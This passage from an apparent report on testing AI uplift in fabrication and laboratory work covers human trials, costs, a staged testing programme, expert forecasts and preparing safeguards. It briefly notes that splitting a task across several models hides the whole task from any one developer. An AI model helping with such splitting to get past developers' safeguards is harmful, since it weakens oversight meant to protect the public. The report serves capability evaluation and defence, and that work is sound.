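Researchers also have to record every human intervention. Approving a command is a small intervention, but a person who approves only the sensible commands is steering the agent. Someone outside the team should test the finished part, because outcomes need careful checking. For example, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a correction in January 2026 revised published claims about what A-Lab, an automated laboratory for new materials, had made and how new the materials were.

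According to the same review, a laboratory can be highly integrated but able to do only a narrow range of mechanical work. An agent that reliably orders flat brackets may fail with a pump that somebody has to assemble, so these tests need a range of objects too. Drones also need more than one kind of test, because flying a drone and helping someone build one are different skills. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in practical settings, have built Drone-Bench, which measures whether a model can fly a drone.

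People can also split a task across several models. No single developer then sees the whole task, and a test of any one model understates the help available.

### Costs and the order of testing

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors (METR, 2026). Good question sets aren't always cheaper. Righetti puts one virology benchmark at about $0.4 million and another set of biology tests at $2.9 million, though developers can rerun both on each new model for very little. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them, rather than money.

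The trial cost about $80 for each hour a participant was scheduled to attend. At that rate, a fabrication trial with 200 people for 40 hours each would cost about $640,000, and one with 400 people about $1.3 million. The smaller figure is probably too low, because much of the cost is fixed. Machines would add little to the total, since a $300 printer for each of the 100 people who need one would cost $30,000.

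Such a trial is too slow to run before every release. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch, and four new leading models appeared while the laboratory trial was under way. Righetti proposes trials about every six months, which would show whether the quicker tests can be trusted in between, but only for releases that a company can reverse. A company can't recall an open-weight model, so any human trial that might change the decision to release it has to come first.

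A sensible programme would start with the cheapest tests. The thresholds below are suggestions, and the people running the programme should set their own before seeing any results.

| Step | What happens | Rough cost | Result that would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | Software checks designs for harmless objects from every new model | Low, once the tests exist | A model passes at least 10 points more tasks than its predecessor |
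| Workshop check | Staff make a random sample of the designs | Thousands of dollars | At least a quarter of the objects work, or the screening scores prove misleading |
| Whole-system test | An agent designs, simulates and orders parts | Tens of thousands of dollars | The agent completes some tasks that need no skilled assembly |
| Pilot with people | About ten beginners per group | Up to about $130,000 | The tasks are safe, and 10% to 50% succeed with a machine but no AI |
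| Four-group trial | 50 to 100 people per group | About $0.6 million to $1.3 million | AI adds at least 15 points with a machine, and the margin of error excludes zero |

The designs for the workshop check should be a random sample, unlike the high-scoring outputs that Liu and colleagues printed. But those researchers found a good way to check their automated scoring, which was to add visible faults to some shapes and confirm that both the AI's and the human judges' scores fell. A screening programme could test its scoring the same way, using latches known to jam.

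The pilot can't measure the interaction, because with ten people per group the margin of error would be about 45 percentage points. Its purpose is to check whether the tasks are too easy or too hard, since the laboratory trial was planned around a wrong estimate of their difficulty. Experts also misjudged it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues quote put completion of the core tasks at 12% without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates. Collecting forecasts takes little effort and makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

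Isolated tests can understate how much a model helps someone with a machine, so an occasional human trial would be worth running even when a model scores poorly in screening. If money is short, a trial of 100 people with machines, half of them with AI, would give a reasonable estimate of uplift for people who already own a printer. Adding the two groups without machines later would be a poor substitute for running all four together, because the models would have changed by then.

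The last step would justify stronger safeguards rather than another test. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to build. For fabrication, developers could prepare by working out which design requests they would restrict if AI added 15 or 30 points, and how many ordinary engineers those restrictions would affect.
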